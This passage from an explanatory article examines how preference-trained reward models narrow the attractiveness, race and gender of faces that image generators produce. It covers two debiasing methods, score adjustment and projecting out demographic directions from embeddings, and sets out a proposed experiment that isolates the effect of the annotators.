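If the bias is in the score, a developer may be able to remove it without collecting new labels. Mannering and colleagues adjust each score S according to the face's estimated attractiveness A:

adjusted score = S + β₀A + β₁

They chose β₀ and β₁ to keep the adjusted scores close to the originals while reducing the mutual information between the scores and attractiveness. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity helps to predict another. They set the two numbers using 1,000 pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5. In another 9,000 pictures, the adjustment reduced the correlation between HPSv3's score and attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09. The correlation also fell for three other reward models and four other generators.

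They did not tune a generator with the adjusted scores, so it is unclear whether its faces would stay varied. Tuning might favour features that raise the reward and make faces prettier in ways the attractiveness model does not detect. The correction also depends on annotators, because the attractiveness model was trained on people's ratings of photographs. If those people considered light skin attractive, the correction would lower the scores of light-skinned faces whether or not the reward model had favoured them.

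*Neutral Reward Filtering for Fair Offline-to-Online Diffusion Alignment* (2026) goes a step further and tunes generators with corrected rewards. Its method looks for directions in the reward model's embedding that reveal a person's apparent race or gender. If e is a picture's embedding and d is such a direction, with a length of 1, the method replaces e with

e − (e · d)d

The reward model calculates its score from the new embedding, which has no component in direction d. In tests on SDXL and Stable Diffusion 1.5, this restored most of the diversity in race and gender that ordinary tuning had removed, without reducing image quality or faithfulness to the prompts.

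The paper measures diversity as entropy. For two genders, entropy is 1 bit when the pictures are evenly split and about 0.47 bits when 90 per cent show the same gender. Restoring the entropy lost during tuning only returns a generator to its earlier balance, so a generator that drew mostly men before tuning would still draw mostly men.

This is good evidence that demographic information in the reward causes much of the narrowing. That information could have come from CLIP's original training on web captions, the annotators' choices or both, and the method doesn't show which because it removes the information regardless of its source.

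### Changing only the annotators

None of these experiments compares two real annotator pools all the way from labels to generated images. In the closest one, Cai and colleagues wrote the labels themselves. Their comparison of HPSv2.0 and PickScore involves different annotators, but the prompts, pictures and instructions also differ.

A direct test would have two pools of annotators judge the same picture pairs under the same instructions. The researchers would train a reward model on each pool's choices, starting from the same version of CLIP, and use each reward model to tune a separate copy of the same generator. They would need to repeat the training several times per pool, because two runs with identical labels can produce somewhat different generators. A third pool, recruited the same way as the first, would show how much the results vary when only the individual people change.

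Labelling would probably be the main expense, since Cai and colleagues tuned their video generator in 200 steps. People should also judge at least a sample of the final pictures. An automatic judge that makes the same random mistakes about both generators will shrink the measured difference between them. If it mislabels one person in ten, a true fall in the share of men from 90 to 61 per cent will be measured as a fall from 82 to 59. But if one pool's preferences lead to softer lighting, and the automatic judge tends to mislabel softly lit men as women, the results will show a change in gender that didn't happen.

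The result would matter for many current generators. Mannering and colleagues checked the 18 open-weight models on a popular leaderboard in August 2026 and found that developers had tuned at least ten of them to match human preferences. Three had no such tuning, and the documentation for the other five was unclear on this point.
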